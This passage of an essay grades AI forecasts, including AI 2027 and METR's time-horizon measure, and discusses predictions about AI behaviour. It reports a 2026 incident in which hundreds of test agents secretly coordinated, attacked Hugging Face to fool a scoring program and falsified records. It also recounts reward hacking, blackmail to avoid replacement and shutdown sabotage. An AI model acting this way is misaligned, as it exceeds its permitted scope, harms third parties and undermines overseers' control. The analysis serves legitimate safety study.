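| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: month by which the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

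Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. People often assume that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate revenue.

### Grading a forecast of the pace

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that their measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the story took about eighteen months in reality. In July 2026, they added that newer data pointed to about 75% of the predicted pace.

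The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To keep those seven from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75% in February, and the median was 84%. They were also grading their own work. They judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but some of these were too vague to be proven wrong. One reader complained that the story had developers updating their models "frequently" but never specified how often.

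During 2025, the group pushed its dates for later milestones further into the future, while models kept improving on tests. Then, in early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for one milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone was the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

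In November 2026 the forecast dates changed sharply again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was causing perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later, which they called very unexpected. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

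In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up research less than the story predicted. The speed-up may have grown quickly since then, but it is hard to measure. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at under 50%.

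Mowshowitz also explains that these dates jump around so much because, when something grows exponentially, a small change in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level. Suppose an ability has to double ten times to reach some milestone, and the next doubling will take four months. If every doubling takes four months, the milestone is 40 months away. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is only 26 months away, so two forecasters who agree on the current rate could still disagree by more than a year.

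### When the tasks run out

METR's best-known measurement illustrates a further difficulty. METR gives skilled people a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which one can write as

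chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

This works well when a model fails many of the longer tasks. When it succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve has to extend beyond the data. Suppose *k* is 1 and the ten longest tasks in a collection each take a person 16 hours. If a model completes eight of them, its estimated horizon is 64 hours. If it completes nine, the estimate is 144 hours, so one lucky success or one badly written task can more than double the result.

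In 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but timing a month-long task requires a person to spend a month on it.

Even an exact time horizon would be hard to turn into a date for when AI could take over a company's programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be enough. If AI progressed at the speed of *AI 2027*, one of their models implied horizons of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and a newer one implied about a year. The forecasters had also shared a graph with one curve drawn incorrectly. By early 2026, progress was at 66% of that curve's pace and 104% of the pace of a central forecast from their model.

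Forecasters tend to lose the ability to measure AI models when they most want it, because a test is informative only while models fail part of it. A model that outperformed people at everything would fail very little of any test that people could write and grade.

### Three predictions about behaviour

Predictions about behaviour rarely come with numbers, so they are harder to grade. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide whether this refuted their prediction, because it covered only behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and users had encouraged some of Grok's.

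The prediction with the best record is that machines would exploit flaws in the goals people gave them. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledged that all the leading language models still exploit such flaws. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for doing so.

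In 2008, Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. For years the evidence was mostly theoretical, but by 2025 researchers could test the idea on language models. Anthropic researchers had models from several developers handle email for an imaginary company, and many resorted to blackmail after reading that an executive planned to replace them. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown.

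These results fit Omohundro's prediction, but the researchers had designed the situations to test whether such behaviour was possible. The blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to keep its position. Language models were also trained on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so they may have been imitating those stories instead of reasoning that an agent can't achieve its goals once it is off.

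The third prediction is the most disputed. Many people remember alignment researchers warning that a machine wouldn't understand what humans value. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device gets her out by blowing up the building. A modern chatbot would immediately identify the problem with this, so the warning looks wrong.

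Yudkowsky and his colleagues deny that they made that prediction. They say the hard part was always getting a machine to care about what people value, however well it understood those values. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supports them, since it describes an AI that knows what its programmers meant but doesn't act on it. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful criticism. He granted that they had expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but argued that they had also thought it would be very hard to build a usable system that judges outcomes roughly as a person would. He wrote that GPT-4 could already do much of this. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't address the hard part.

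Given Barnett's point, I think the pessimists were partly wrong, at least about the order of events. Few of them wrote as if a machine people could talk to about ethics would come well before a dangerous one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unplanned event tested all three predictions. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software in a specified way and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

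Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Before the investigation, most people assumed that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program so that they could fool it.

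Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack when it was growing fastest. Each agent could have several reasons. The model found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions were the main reason for about 30%. The researchers warn that they didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

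The agents also mistakenly believed that the attack could improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the attack couldn't have helped. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass might have predicted that they would cheat but go no further. To predict the attack, a forecaster would also have had to know about their false belief.

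The incident fits the prediction about flawed goals very well. It is also relevant to the dispute about values, because the agents understood well enough what people would object to. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried.

Omohundro's prediction did less well. The classifier found a broad interest in gaining access to computers and accounts in 66 of the 100 agents, much as he would have expected. But some agents volunteered for experiments that would end their run and probably make them fail their task, because the results would help the others. These agents may have adopted the group's goal, which ending one run served. If so, a forecaster has to know whose goal an agent will adopt before using the theory to predict whether it will protect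 itself.

The incident also doesn't settle whether AI failures will look like industrial accidents, as the Hot Mess paper predicted. The agents pursued one aim for days and divided up the work, unlike the paper's example of a machine distracted by French poetry. But they also got in each other's way and spent all that effort trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

### Foreseen in kind, missed in detail

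People disagree about how surprising the Hugging Face incident was. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that nothing about it was "conceptually new or surprising". Models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. *AI 2027*, which he helped write, had argued that training models to complete tasks would make them pursue success in ways nobody intended. But he also thought the agents were trying to get the answers, as OpenAI's first statement had suggested.

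In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong before she joined the investigation. She hadn't expected so many separate agents or so much communication between them. She had also been wrong about their motive, and hadn't expected them to make sacrifices for each other or try to falsify records of what they had done. The attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scoring program, and the investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

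Alexander and Cotra can both be right, since he judged the predictions on the kind of behaviour and she on the details. But safeguards depend on the details. For example, a company that expects a lone agent to cheat might check each agent's work separately and so miss 1,200 agents helping each other.

OpenAI had some warning before the attack. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and one team had already noticed, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Someone tracking this communication could have predicted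 the tendency, if not the attack. But OpenAI reviewed the records knowing what to look for, which nobody had known in May.

### Which past cases count

An insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash can look at drivers of the same age, with the same car, or in the same town. These groups have different crash rates, and the driver belongs to all of them. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem. The insurer can collect more data to see which groups predict crashes best, but nobody can do this for a general superhuman AI, because none has ever existed.

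The choice of setting already affects predictions about current models. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of events, including impossible tasks and agents that almost never gave up. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in agents' messages. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. A forecaster who applied the rate from one setting to the other would be wrong by that factor, even with the same model.

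Cotra instead compared the July attack with the typical publicly known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent altered a test so that it would pass. She judged that AI had gone more than halfway from there to a full takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. The comparison is a good reason for alarm, but nobody has a scale for measuring "halfway", and two incidents are weak evidence of a trend. If the July attack was an outlier, the next serious incident may be milder. If OpenAI hadn't noticed earlier serious incidents, the trend may be less steep than it looks.

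There are good reasons to expect a superhuman AI to resemble the models before it. Developers will probably build it with similar methods, training it on human writing and rewarding it for completed tasks. Some tendencies have also persisted despite enormous gains in ability. The program in the boat race couldn't read, and the agents in July could run a joint research project, but both exploited the way people scored them. Superhuman Go programs still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit. And if progress comes in small steps, the last model before a superhuman one will be only slightly less capable, so people will be able to study a similar model first.

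Small changes from one model to the next can still add up to a large one. If a tendency has a 90% chance of surviving each step from one model to the next, the chance that it survives ten steps is only about 35%. People would have to measure it again in each new model, and faster progress leaves them less time to do so. If AI systems take over much of the research, they may also change the training methods, and then new models would no longer be trained in a similar way to earlier ones.

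The more serious objection is that every model in the record has worked under people who could switch it off. OpenAI shut down the model behind the July attack within days of discovering the attack. A superhuman AI might be the first that could prevent a shutdown, and it might know that it could. The behaviour of earlier models is not direct evidence of what an AI would do in that position, just as records of London tides could not have shown Cook what to expect off Queensland. A forecaster who knew why models exploit their scores, or why the agents in July ignored their own doubts, could at least work out whether those causes would still operate. Without that knowledge, the manager must guess how much the long record of replaceable AIs that handled purchasing applies to one she can't replace.
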